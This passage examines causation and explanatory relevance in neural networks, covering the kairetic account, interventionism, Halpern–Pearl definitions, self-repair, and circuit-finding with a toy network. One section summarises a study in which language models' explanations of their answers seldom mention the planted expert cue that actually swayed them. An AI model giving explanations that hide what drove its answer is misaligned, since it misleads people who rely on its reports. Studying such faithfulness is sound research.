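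The result also depends on how finely we describe the effect. Strevens distinguishes a state of affairs, such as the jar's breaking, from a concrete event, which includes the exact path of every shard. Almost every physical influence, including the gravity of bystanders, is needed to explain the concrete event, but most of these influences make no difference to whether the jar broke. A model's answering yes is likewise a state of affairs, while an exact output score is closer to a concrete event.

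Logical entailment alone would count too many things as causes. In one of Strevens's examples, horns always sound at the same moment on both shores of the Bosphorus, and the soldiers on each shore assemble when they hear their own horn. So if the European horn sounds, we can deduce that the soldiers on the Asian shore assemble, although they can't hear that horn. The same problem arises in N, where a is 1 whenever p is 2. We can deduce a = 1 from p = 2, but no arrow leads from p to a, and setting p by hand leaves a unchanged.

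A second trick makes any irrelevant fact look indispensable. Suppose someone sneezed on the day of the murder. We can replace "the vizier poisoned the wine" with two statements, "someone sneezed" and "either nobody sneezed or the vizier poisoned the wine". Together they entail the poisoning, but neither does alone, so the sneeze appears to be a cause of the death.

Strevens blocks both deductions by requiring causal entailment: every step of the deduction must correspond to a link in the web of influence. Hall raises problems for this notion in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Strevens leaves the correspondence largely intuitive. We can define it more precisely for a neural network. Each step must follow an arrow of the computation graph, in the arrow's direction, using the function that the network computes there.

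### The kairetic procedure

Mackie's test can count needlessly precise conditions as causes. If the cannonball weighed exactly 2 kg, removing this condition leaves open that it weighed 2 grams, too light to break the jar, so the exact weight counts as a cause. Strevens therefore allows conditions to be loosened as well as removed. We can replace "2 kg" with "between 1 and 10 kg", because any ball in that range would have broken the jar and been light enough to throw. The difference-maker is then that the ball was fairly heavy.

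In *Depth*, his 2008 book on explanation, Strevens develops this idea into the kairetic account, which he names after the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point. We use it to explain an event roughly as follows.

1. Choose the state of affairs to explain.
2. Write down a causal model, meaning a set of true statements about influences and laws that causally entails it.
3. Delete every statement that the entailment doesn't need.
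4. Replace the remaining statements with weaker ones, as long as the entailment holds.
5. Stop before the model loses its cohesion.

Strevens calls the result an explanatory kernel. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the kernel has to optimise generality, cohesion and accuracy together.

Cohesion keeps us from weakening a model by joining unrelated causes with "or". If a rock broke a bottle, "a rock hit the bottle or there was a sonic boom" is weaker than "a rock hit the bottle" and may still entail the breaking, but it is a worse explanation. Strevens requires that all the processes that could make the model true form one continuous region when we compare them by their fundamental physics, which rock impacts and sonic booms don't.

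It is hard to say in general what counts as a neighbour. Strevens accepts aircraft wings of different materials and flexibility as neighbours. But he seems committed to saying that Suzy's and Billy's throws at the bottle are not neighbours, however similar the rocks, since otherwise the later rock would count as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says these judgments need a more principled basis, though it doesn't call them wrong. Providing one is harder for networks, because there is no agreed measure of how similar two of their computations are.

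### Running the procedure on N

On input 1, N has a = 1, b = 1, p = 2 and q = −2. With the formula y = min(1, a + b) + p + q and the threshold of 0.5, these values entail that y = 1 and the answer is yes. Before we delete any of these values, we have to decide what values a component could take when its value is left unspecified. We let each component take any value between those it has on input 0 and input 1, so a and b lie between 0 and 1, p between 0 and 2, and q between −2 and 0.

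When a = 1, we can delete b because min(1, a + b) equals 1 for every permitted b. We can't then delete a, because a and b could both be 0, making y = 0. If we delete a first, we have to keep b. Each therefore belongs to a minimal sufficient model, though no minimal model contains both, and the but-for test misses both.

For p and q, deleting and loosening lead to different models. If we only delete, we can drop q, since y = 1 + 2 + q is at least 1 for every permitted q. We can't drop p, because p = 0 with q = −2 would give y = −1. If we loosen instead, we can replace "p = 2 and q = −2" with the single condition p + q > −0.5, which implies y = 1 + p + q > 0.5. This condition is more general than keeping p = 2 and leaving q open, because it also covers cases such as p = q = 0.

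The exact values of p and q thus drop out of the explanation. The two roughly cancel, but the yes requires only that q not outweigh p by 0.5 or more, and p could outweigh q by any amount. The unsigned influence scores rank p and q highest, even though their individual sizes are irrelevant to the yes as long as this condition holds.

Strevens thinks this also allows scientists to idealise, or describe things inaccurately, when the inaccuracy concerns something that makes no difference. For example, a researcher could explain N's yes with a simpler network in which p and q are always zero. That would misdescribe N, but it would convey that the sizes of p and q don't matter here.

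Now let the target be "y is exactly 1" instead of "yes". If b is left open, a has to be exactly 1, and p + q has to be exactly 0. The separate values of p and q still drop out, but the slack of 0.5 is gone. Suppose N had a fifth component, which adds 0.02 to the score on input 1 and always adds between 0 and 0.02. We could delete it from an explanation of the yes, but we would need it to explain why the score is exactly 1.02.

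We can combine a and b into one condition only if that condition is cohesive. The combined condition, "a + b is at least 1", is weaker than "a = 1", and if each component is either on or off, it means "a or b is on". If processes are neighbours when their activations are close, the condition is cohesive, because we can move gradually from a = 1, b = 0 to a = 0, b = 1 while the sum stays at 1. If they are neighbours only when the same parts produce the output, it isn't cohesive, because a and b reach the output along different arrows. Strevens's verdict on the two rocks suggests the second, stricter reading. In N, however, a and b copy the same input and enter the same sum with equal weight, so an explanation seems to lose nothing by treating them as one.

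Strevens sketches another answer in *Mackie Remixed*. In his example, two guards throw scimitars at an intruder at the same moment, and each blade pierces his heart. Once we remove the detail, a description of one throw fits the other equally well. This leaves one model that mentions a single throw without specifying which. Strevens thinks this matches our uncertainty about whether to call each throw a cause. For N, the explanation would be that one of the components in the capped sum is on, with no fact about which one explains the output.

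The more we loosen the condition, the less helpful it becomes. The weakest condition that guarantees a yes is min(1, a + b) + p + q > 0.5, which is N's own rule for answering yes and mentions all four components. Cohesion doesn't rule out this condition if we measure closeness by activations, because the values that satisfy it form a single connected region. To learn more, we have to hold some facts about N fixed and ask about the rest.

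### Explanatory frameworks

Strevens puts such fixed facts in a framework, a set of presuppositions that scientists put aside while they explain something else. Often they treat part of a system as a black box. They assume that it does its job but don't explain how, and the cohesion requirement doesn't apply inside the box.

The Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, are a standard example. They apply to both lions and zebras and spiders and flies, whose hunts have little in common physically. Strevens accepts explanations that use the equations within a framework, but thinks we could in principle deepen them by describing the underlying mechanisms that the framework leaves out. The philosopher Angela Potochnik objects that scientists who use the equations seem content with them as they are.

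In N, we could take as background that p and q cancel. The yes then depends only on a and b. Or we could take a = b = 1 as background and ask about p and q. If we put s = min(1, a + b) in a black box, then s = 1 and the condition on p and q together explain the yes, and we no longer need to decide whether "a or b" is cohesive.

Here, "explanatory framework" has a broader meaning than it does for Strevens, including choices such as the target behaviour and the contrast. His defence of frameworks doesn't automatically extend to these choices. Opening a black box can deepen an explanation, but replacing "yes" with an exact score as the target changes what is being explained.

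### What-if questions

James Woodward, another philosopher of science, bases relevance on experiments instead of deductions. On his interventionist theory, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must not affect E except through C. To explain why E has a certain value, we cite a true generalisation linking C to E, state the actual value of C, and show how E would have differed if C had been different. We can then answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

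The theory removes irrelevant facts without a deletion procedure. In an example from Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. For N, we could say that y = min(1, 2u) for inputs between 0 and 1, that u was 1, and that the answer would have been no if u had been 0.25 or less.

Some generalisations hold over a wider range of conditions than others. Hooke's law predicts the force of a spring until someone stretches it too far. In N, raising a raises y by the same amount, but only while a + b is below 1. On input 0, setting a to 1 changes the answer to yes, so a is a cause of the answer in Woodward's sense. On input 1, no permitted change to a alone has any effect. A true claim about what a component can do in the network therefore doesn't establish what it did in one run, which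 formal definitions of actual causation try to determine.

Hitchcock and Woodward use this approach to distinguish deep explanations, such as Newton's account of the tides, from shallow ones, such as saying that a car sped up because the driver pressed the pedal. In the interventionist theory, an explanation's depth depends mainly on how wide a range of interventions its generalisation holds under.

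But this creates a problem for anyone who wants short explanations. Franklin-Hall and Weslake have objected that the most detailed description of a system always answers the most what-if questions. By that standard, the best explanation of any answer from a language model would be its complete computation, which is what we started with. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, thinks the worst one can say of extra detail is that it explains too much. Strevens's procedure, by contrast, discards detail.

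The two approaches fit together better if we first say which what-if questions matter. Philosophers do this by making the question contrastive, asking why the output is yes rather than no, or why the score is 1 rather than 3. Setting q to zero makes no difference to whether N answers yes or no, but it accounts for the whole difference between a score of 1 and a score of 3.

### Parts of a mechanism

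In 2007, Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed mutual manipulability as a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind a phenomenon. As *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) describes it, a part is relevant if experimenters can change the phenomenon by changing the part, and can also change the part by changing the phenomenon. If they can do neither, the part is irrelevant. Craver used the test to exclude by-products. For example, blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a mental task, but preventing the rise wouldn't stop them from performing it, so the blood flow is not part of the mechanism.

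Critics pointed out that the second half of the test requires an impossible experiment. A phenomenon consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the whole cleanly and then watch the effect spread to the parts. In 2021 Craver and colleagues replaced the test with one that treats a phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output. A part belongs to the mechanism if three experiments succeed:

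- blocking the part while supplying the input alters or prevents the output;
- stimulating the part produces the output;
- supplying the input and getting the output comes with activity in the part.

The activity in all three experiments must be of the same kind and in overlapping ranges. This condition is easy to meet in a neural network because a researcher can patch in exactly the activation the component has in an ordinary run.

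In N, with "yes" as the output, only p passes both the blocking and stimulation experiments. Setting p to zero on input 1 gives a no, and patching in p = 2 on input 0 gives a yes. The components a and b fail the blocking experiment because when either is blocked, the other still produces a yes. Blocking q doesn't change the yes, and stimulating it on input 0 doesn't produce one. If we instead define the output as a score of exactly 1, p fails too, because stimulating it gives a score of 2.

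Craver and colleagues anticipated failures like those of a and b. People have two kidneys, and either can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one may have no effect even though both belong to the mechanism. Craver and colleagues therefore treat success in the three experiments as sufficient but not necessary for relevance. Baumgartner and Casini object that the new test then never establishes that a part is irrelevant, which was half of what Craver originally wanted. They also argue that it turns the relation between a mechanism and its parts into ordinary causation. An interpretability researcher can accept the second result, but the first is a serious limitation when most of the work is ruling components out.

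### The choices behind an interpretability result

Any study that uses patching to find the components behind a behaviour has to settle several matters first, as the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" illustrates.

- **Target behaviour:** the model's top answer is "Mary", or the model answers with any name at all.
- **Metric:** a difference between two logits, a probability, or a record of right and wrong answers.
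- **Contrast input:** the other prompt whose activations the researcher patches in.
- **Background:** whatever stays fixed, such as the attention patterns.
- **Inputs:** this one prompt, or a thousand similar ones with other names.
- **Variables:** layers, heads, neurons or directions.
- **Threshold:** how large an effect must be before a component counts.

Changing just one of these can make a different component the relevant one. For example, an invented model has two components of interest, G and R. G adds 3 to the logit of every name in the prompt, and R subtracts 2 from the logit of any name that appears twice. The rest of the model gives both names a logit of 0 and the word "the" a logit of 2.

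| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Without G | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Without R | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If we ask why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", R makes the difference. Without R the two names tie, while without G "Mary" still leads by 2. If we ask why it prefers "Mary" to "the", G makes the difference and R is irrelevant. If we ask why "Mary" is the top answer, we need both R and G. The prompt, the model and the interventions are the same in all three cases.

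The result of patching also depends on the contrast input. If the second prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to", G does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. Patching R lowers "Mary" to 1 and raises "John" to 3. A second prompt about a teacher and a nurse, without any names, would also reveal G's effect, because G would have no names to raise. A researcher who reports that "the model's answer depends on R" should therefore specify the alternative answer and the alternative prompt.

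### A matched control for a particular cue

Contrasts also help separate components that carry a specific piece of information from components the model needs to produce text in general. Eftekharizadeh (2026) used contrasts in *What Would Falsify It?* to investigate whether language models draw on the real cause of an answer when they explain it afterwards.

To introduce a known cause, the study placed a sentence before multiple-choice questions claiming that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. In three small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet the models' explanations mentioned the expert in fewer than 2 percent of cases for two of the models and 6.4 percent for the third. The computation behind the explanation might use the cue without mentioning it,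 or it might construct a reason from the answer alone.

Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the run in which a model chose its answer into the run in which it explained the answer. This moved the measured output by 0.194. Activations from a run whose cue named a different wrong option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect was the same whichever option the cue named. The 0.194 shift therefore does not show that the activations carry the cue into the explanation. A version of the experiment with neutral text of matching length estimated the part of the effect specific to the cue at −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

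The patched site makes a difference when the framework's contrast is between patching and leaving the run alone, but it makes no detectable difference when the contrast is between one cue and another. Only the cue contrast bears on whether the explanation uses the cue.

The same problem affected attempts to locate the cue in individual components. In earlier development work with another type of cue, 24 of 476 components recovered 91 percent of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as randomly chosen components matched for layer and type. When Eftekharizadeh scored the effect over the full text sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104 percent of the effect. So a short list of influential components can consist of parts that matter for almost any output.

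A third experiment shows how closely the control has to match. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three models, Eftekharizadeh found directions in activation space that predicted the cue, accounting for about 95 percent of the relevant variation. Intervening along them affected the explanation more than intervening along random directions with similar geometry. But directions fitted by the same method to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The study's rule, fixed in advance, required them to reproduce reliably less than half, so the result failed. It would have passed if the random directions had been the only control.

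Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the evidence didn't show that the explanations use the cue. The models might use it through another direction, or through components the study didn't test. A fourth, smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion in one type of intervention, but the edits along the cue and control directions differed in size, which weakens the result.

The study's contrast also has a flaw, which Eftekharizadeh acknowledges. The answer under discussion stayed the same while the cue changed, so the original cue agreed with that answer and the replacement contradicted it. Even a clear positive result could have reflected whether the cue agreed with the answer rather than which option the cue indicated. A control can rule out only the alternative explanations that researchers thought of when designing it.

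### Is relevance in the eye of the researcher?

One objection to the difference-making account is that it makes explanation subjective. If the relevant components change whenever a researcher picks a new contrast, the result seems to describe the researcher's interests rather than the network.

Defenders can reply that the researcher's choice of question doesn't determine the answer. In the earlier example, people may disagree about whether to compare "Mary" with "John" or with "the", but once they have chosen "John", G is irrelevant whatever they would prefer, because anyone who removes it will find that "Mary" still leads by 2. Results for different contrasts don't conflict either, since they answer different questions, and all of them can be computed from a single record of the network's logits.

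Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and the level that matters depends on their goals. Interpretability researchers often worry that their methods find more or fewer features depending on the settings, which Williams and colleagues consider a defect only if one set of features is uniquely correct. They recommend judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

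Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite view. They hold that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match the network's own, layer by layer. By this standard, the simplified version of N without p and q is unfaithful even though it gives the right output on both inputs, because it predicts 0 where N has 2 and −2.

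The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Someone who wants to reconstruct N's algorithm should reject the simplified version, but someone who wants to know why N answered yes has a good reason to prefer it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs, so researchers who use their standard still have to choose that distribution. But under their standard, an explanation can be wrong even when it gets the output right, which may not be true under a purely practical standard.

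The reply to the charge of subjectivity leaves two difficulties. One is that a researcher who wants a component to look irrelevant can search for a contrast that makes it look that way. Fixing the choices before seeing the results, as Eftekharizadeh did, prevents this search but doesn't show that the chosen contrast was the right one.

The other difficulty is that two people can both ask why N answered yes rather than no and still disagree about how far an unmentioned component may vary. If b stays between 0 and 1, a = 1 is enough to fill the capped sum, and we can leave b out of the explanation. If b may fall to −1, a = 1 is no longer enough, because min(1, 1 − 1) = 0, and the explanation must include b. N never produces b = −1 on its own, but a researcher can set b to that value, and the question "why yes rather than no?" doesn't determine whether that possibility should count.

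## Components that are redundant, held in reserve or cancelled out

Every test for causes must specify how far the other components may vary. In the but-for test, which is the simplest, we change one component and let the rest of the network run as usual. This works when the component is the only source of what it supplies. But another component may supply the same thing, a backup may take over, or the change may reach the output by two routes that cancel. The component then influences the output even though the output doesn't depend on it, so causal influence and explanatory relevance can give different answers about what drives the network.

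### Two rocks and a boulder

Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two or more causes are active and each alone is sufficient for the effect. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, as in Hall's version, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed, they call it preemption. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test in both cases, but Billy's throw seems to be a cause only if the rocks land together.

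Dependence can also fail to pass along a chain, which means it isn't transitive. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but his survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since he would have lived if it had never moved. The boulder both puts him in danger and makes him duck, which removes the danger. This is a problem for Lewis, who defined causation as a chain of dependence. Hall can avoid it by treating the ducking like Billy's shot at the enemy pilot, as something the outcome depends on but that doesn't help to produce it.

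In N, a and b overdetermine the capped sum on input 1. If we hold a and b at 1 and let the input u change only p and q, we get the hiker's situation, with u = 1 as the boulder, q = −2 as the danger and p = 2 as the ducking. The value of p depends on u, and the yes depends on p, because setting p to zero when u = 1 lowers the score to −1. But the yes doesn't depend on u, because the score is 1 + 2u − 2u = 1 for every u.

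Preemption requires a variant of N in which b is only a reserve. This variant adds a component, r = b × (1 − a), and its score is y = a + r + p + q. When a is 1, r is 0 and b has no effect. When a is 0, r equals b. As long as a and b are each 0 or 1, a + r equals min(1, a + b), so interventions on a, b, p and q give the same results in both networks, and we have to look at r to tell them apart.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

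The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation, which concerns what caused an outcome on a particular occasion. They apply the but-for test after changing some of the circumstances. Suzy's throw is a cause because the breaking would have depended on it if Billy hadn't thrown. In their 2001 version, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

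1. X = x and the outcome both occur in the actual run.
2. We can divide the variables into a group Z, which includes X, and a group W, and find values x′ and w′ such that (a) the outcome fails to occur when X = x′ and W = w′, and (b) it does occur when X = x and W = w′, even if we also return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous: if it is a set of variables, no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

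Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, describes Z as the causal process and W as what lies outside it. Changing W may reveal the effect of X, but condition (b) rules out changes that interfere too much with the process.

Halpern and Pearl tightened condition (b) in 2005 to handle cases like this one. A prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C shoots him. A loads the gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C hadn't shot. The 2005 version excludes A's loading by requiring condition (b) to hold even when we change only some of the variables in W. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further by allowing us to hold the variables in W only at their actual values. Condition (b) then holds automatically,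 so he drops it.

On input 1, N answers yes. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, a is a cause of that answer, because if we put b in W and set it to 0, the answer is yes when a = 1 and no when a = 0. By the same argument, b is also a cause. Under the 2015 revision, we can't set b to 0, so a alone is not a cause. The pair "a = 1 and b = 1" is a cause, and a and b are each part of it. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, in which lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough. He suggests that the revision has an advantage here, because it distinguishes this fire from one that needed both.

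Since p passes the but-for test, it is a cause in every version. But q is not a cause in any version, because moving it from −2 to 0 raises the score whatever we do to the other components, so it can never turn a yes into a no.

The revision also gives a sensible result in the reserve variant. If we freeze r at its actual value of 0 and set a to 0, the score falls to 0 and the answer changes to no, so a is a cause by itself. b is not, because it can affect the score only through r, and r stays at 0 whatever b is as long as a = 1. The definition therefore distinguishes a from b, which interventions on a and b alone cannot do.

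Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a measure of how responsible a cause X is for an outcome. X's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on X. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is critical, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters in the majority has a responsibility of 1. In N, we have to change b before the yes output depends on a, so a has a responsibility of 1/2.

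| | a = 1 | b = 1 | p = 2 | q = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Definitions of 2001 and 2005 | cause | cause | cause | not a cause |
| Revision of 2015 | part of a cause | part of a cause | cause | not a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

If the capped sum had 100 equal inputs instead of two, each would have a responsibility of 1/100. Unlike a list of causes, the measure reflects how much redundancy there is. But it counts only how many variables we change, not by how much, and it depends on which changes we allow. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 when her rock arrives first. That is correct only if we rule out the case where Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock still misses. If we allow that case, her throw is critical without any other change, and her responsibility is 1.

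Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *What Caused What?*, consider every contingency instead of choosing one. Part of their method is to calculate the probability of an outcome when a component has a given value, weighting all combinations of the other components' values equally. Suppose that each component of N can take the two values it has on inputs 0 and 1. The probability of a yes is then 5/8 overall. It rises to 3/4 if a = 1 and to 7/8 if p = 2, and it falls to 3/8 if q = −2. These figures show that a contributes to the yes, without any special treatment of b, and that q works against it. However, only two of the sixteen combinations occur when N runs undisturbed, so most of the weight goes to states that a researcher would have to create.

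None of these proposals has won general acceptance. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is correct, and Hitchcock concludes that none of them fits all our judgments. Hitchcock suggests that actual causation is a specialised concept built on a more basic causal structure, and that it may be partly subjective even if the structure isn't.

### Backup heads and self-repair

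In 2022, Wang and colleagues found something like preemption while studying how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, completes sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. When they ablated attention heads that were important for the task, other heads compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) identifies these backup heads as the first known case of self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour to make up for an ablation. Part of the explanation is copy suppression, in which some heads lower the score of a word that earlier components are already promoting. Ablating those earlier components therefore weakens the suppression too.

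McGrath and colleagues looked for the effect in factual recall. They gave their model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured how much each layer directly contributed to the top answer's score. Then they ablated one layer and measured the others again. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 substantially raised the contribution of the attention part of layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLPs, which had been lowering the top answer's score, now lowered it less.

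These backups appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. The compensation was only partial, and McGrath and colleagues called these first examples largely anecdotal before analysing every layer.

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when a single head is ablated on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data, and ablated one head at a time by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation reduces the head's direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

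Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in models of other sizes and families. The repair was incomplete, and its amount varied widely from one token to the next for the same head. Sometimes the logit of the correct token rose after the ablation. A single redundancy figure for later heads, such as 70 percent, would therefore be wrong for most heads and most tokens.

Some of this repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S that grows with the size of the stream. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is below S, and everything that remains gets amplified. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change for a head in the last layer, with no other components after it:

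change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 percent change in scale makes up for more than half of the head's lost contribution. In one head of a smaller Pythia model, S/S′ was above 1 for 91 percent of the tokens on which the head mattered most, and for all of them under zero ablation. The researchers estimate that scaling may account for around 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects.

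The weakening MLPs are a different case. Suppose that N computed q as −p instead of −2u. Ordinary runs would be the same, but intervening on p would now change q. Setting p to zero would also set q to zero, and the score would stay at 1. Removing p would then have a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of 0. Self-repair would be complete even though no other component had taken over p's role, because q would have stopped cancelling p.

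The comparison with Billy's rock therefore fits only part of the evidence, such as the increased contribution of layer 20. For that part, counting paths works better than ablating components one at a time. On input 1 in the reserve variant, a has a direct route to the score with a slope of 1 and a route through r with a slope of −1, while b's only route has a slope of 0. The unsigned sum is 2 for a and 0 for b, which matches the judgment that a produced the score. The signed sum is 0 for both.

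The difference-making account can reach the same verdict, but only with information about the route. Halpern's revision does so by holding r fixed, which requires the researcher to know about r. Strevens's procedure has more trouble, since b = 1 guarantees a + r = 1 for every a between 0 and 1, and only the requirement of cohesion could exclude b. Neither verdict helps someone predict what will happen after removing a, because that person needs to know about b.

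### Removing components and inserting them

Removing N's components one at a time from the run with u = 1 (noising) identifies only p, since removing a, b or q leaves the answer at yes. Inserting them one at a time into the run with u = 0 (denoising) identifies a, b and p, because each changes the answer from no to yes. The results differ because b still fills the capped sum when a is removed from the first run, but b is 0 in the second run, so inserting a is enough to change the answer.

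The results are reversed for components that work only together. If a fire needs both lightning and a match, taking away either one prevents it, but adding either one alone doesn't start it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this an AND gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In an OR gate, either input is enough, and in an ADDER gate, every input contributes separately. They show that noising recovers AND gates completely, denoising recovers OR gates completely, and either method recovers ADDER gates completely.

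Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. Those that estimate effects from slopes miss OR gates entirely, because a and b had slopes of zero. Those that remove edges one at a time keep only one input to each OR gate, and the order of the search determines which. If the search starts with a, it removes a because the output doesn't change, then keeps b because the output now depends on it; starting with b leaves a instead. Either resulting circuit reproduces the answer but omits one of the redundant inputs.

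Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this problem affects interpretability research in general. Simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life, but many neurons in a layer act at once, and some probably have similar effects. Researchers can often remove large parts of a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without much loss in performance, which also suggests redundancy. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum activation, ablating either one will do little, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Preemption is easier to detect, because researchers can ablate the components they have already found and see which others become important. With overdetermination, it isn't clear which components to ablate first, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

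Mueller considers two replies. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. But networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the search would systematically miss components that store the more redundant kinds. The second reply is that effects in networks come in degrees, so a redundant component should still have a small measurable effect. Mueller answers that this effect may be too small to notice, and that researchers usually end up applying a threshold, which again sorts components into causes and non-causes. He recommends both ablating components when they are active and activating them when they are not.

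Mueller pointed out a gap in the argument. There were examples of preemption in large language models and plenty of evidence of redundancy, but nobody had shown a group of components that were all active and each sufficient for the same effect. When several components push a model towards one answer, their effects usually add up, in which case each can be detected by itself.

Chen and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small with both noising and denoising. They classified edges found only by noising as parts of AND gates, edges found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and edges found by both as parts of ADDER gates. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, they then removed one or two edges leading to the same component and measured how much the output probabilities changed. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For AND gates, removing one edge changed the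 probabilities about as much as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two edges changed them considerably more than removing one.

Part of this result follows from the method, since an edge that noising misses is by definition one whose removal does little. The roles of the components that the gates connect are more informative. Chen and colleagues compared the gates with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to heads. The inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same role, while the inputs to an AND gate usually had different ones, as we would expect if OR gates join interchangeable components. ADDER edges end up in the wrong group if one search keeps more edges than the other, so the researchers kept the numbers equal.

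Still, the experiment doesn't quite fill Mueller's gap. Removing or inserting a and b has the same effects in N as in its reserve variant, so a pattern typical of an OR gate could come from either preemption or overdetermination. Chen and colleagues describe OR gates as linking backup paths. To establish overdetermination, we would also need to show that both inputs carry a signal to the next component in the undisturbed run, and that neither suppresses the other. The ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two types, which agrees with Mueller's remark that effects usually add up.

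The difference-making account handles overdetermination better, as long as we test sets of components. Averaging slopes between u = 0 and u = 1 gives a and b half of the credit each, which is better than giving them none. But they would get the same credit if N used (a + b)/2 instead of min(1, a + b). In that network, removing a lowers the score to 0.5, which isn't enough for a yes. The path scores therefore don't show that a is dispensable in N but indispensable in the network that averages. Halpern's revision distinguishes the two cases, since a is only part of a cause in N but a full cause in the other network.

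### Producing an outcome and rerouting it

The Halpern–Pearl definitions do less well when routes cancel. In Hitchcock's example, Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy blocks it. Her throw didn't cause the window to stay intact. But if the model has a variable for the rock's flight, we can keep the rock in flight while removing the throw. Billy, who reacts only to the throw, then doesn't block the rock, and the window breaks. The definitions therefore count the throw as a cause of the window's survival. The same thing happens in N with a and b held at 1. If we hold q at −2 and set u to 0, p falls to 0 and the answer becomes no, so u = 1 counts as a cause of the yes, even though the answer would have been yes without it.

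*Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) proposes a definition with three requirements to separate producing an outcome from merely rerouting it. Its main example is a switch that sends current through one of two circuits. Either circuit turns on the same light, so the light goes on whatever the switch's position. Freezing the unused circuit in its inactive state makes the light depend on the switch, so Halpern's revised definition counts the switch as a cause.

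- **Dependence:** changing X, perhaps together with some other variables, changes the outcome, and no smaller set of changes would. The other variables can take any values, but they must be ones that changing X leaves as they were.
- **Production:** there is a path from X to the outcome on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- **Asymmetry:** if X had its alternative value, that value would not in turn count as a cause of the same outcome by the same two tests.

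Both circuits change when the switch does, so we may not freeze either. Flipping the switch then leaves the light on, so the switch isn't a cause. With the two rocks, Billy's throw doesn't depend on Suzy's, so we may suppose that he didn't throw, and her throw passes. Billy's throw fails the production test when Suzy's rock arrives first. Whether or not he throws, his rock doesn't hit the bottle, so the intermediate step on his path never changes. If the rocks land together, both throws are causes. The definition also excludes u = 1 in the hiker's version of N, because p and q both change with u and we may not freeze either.

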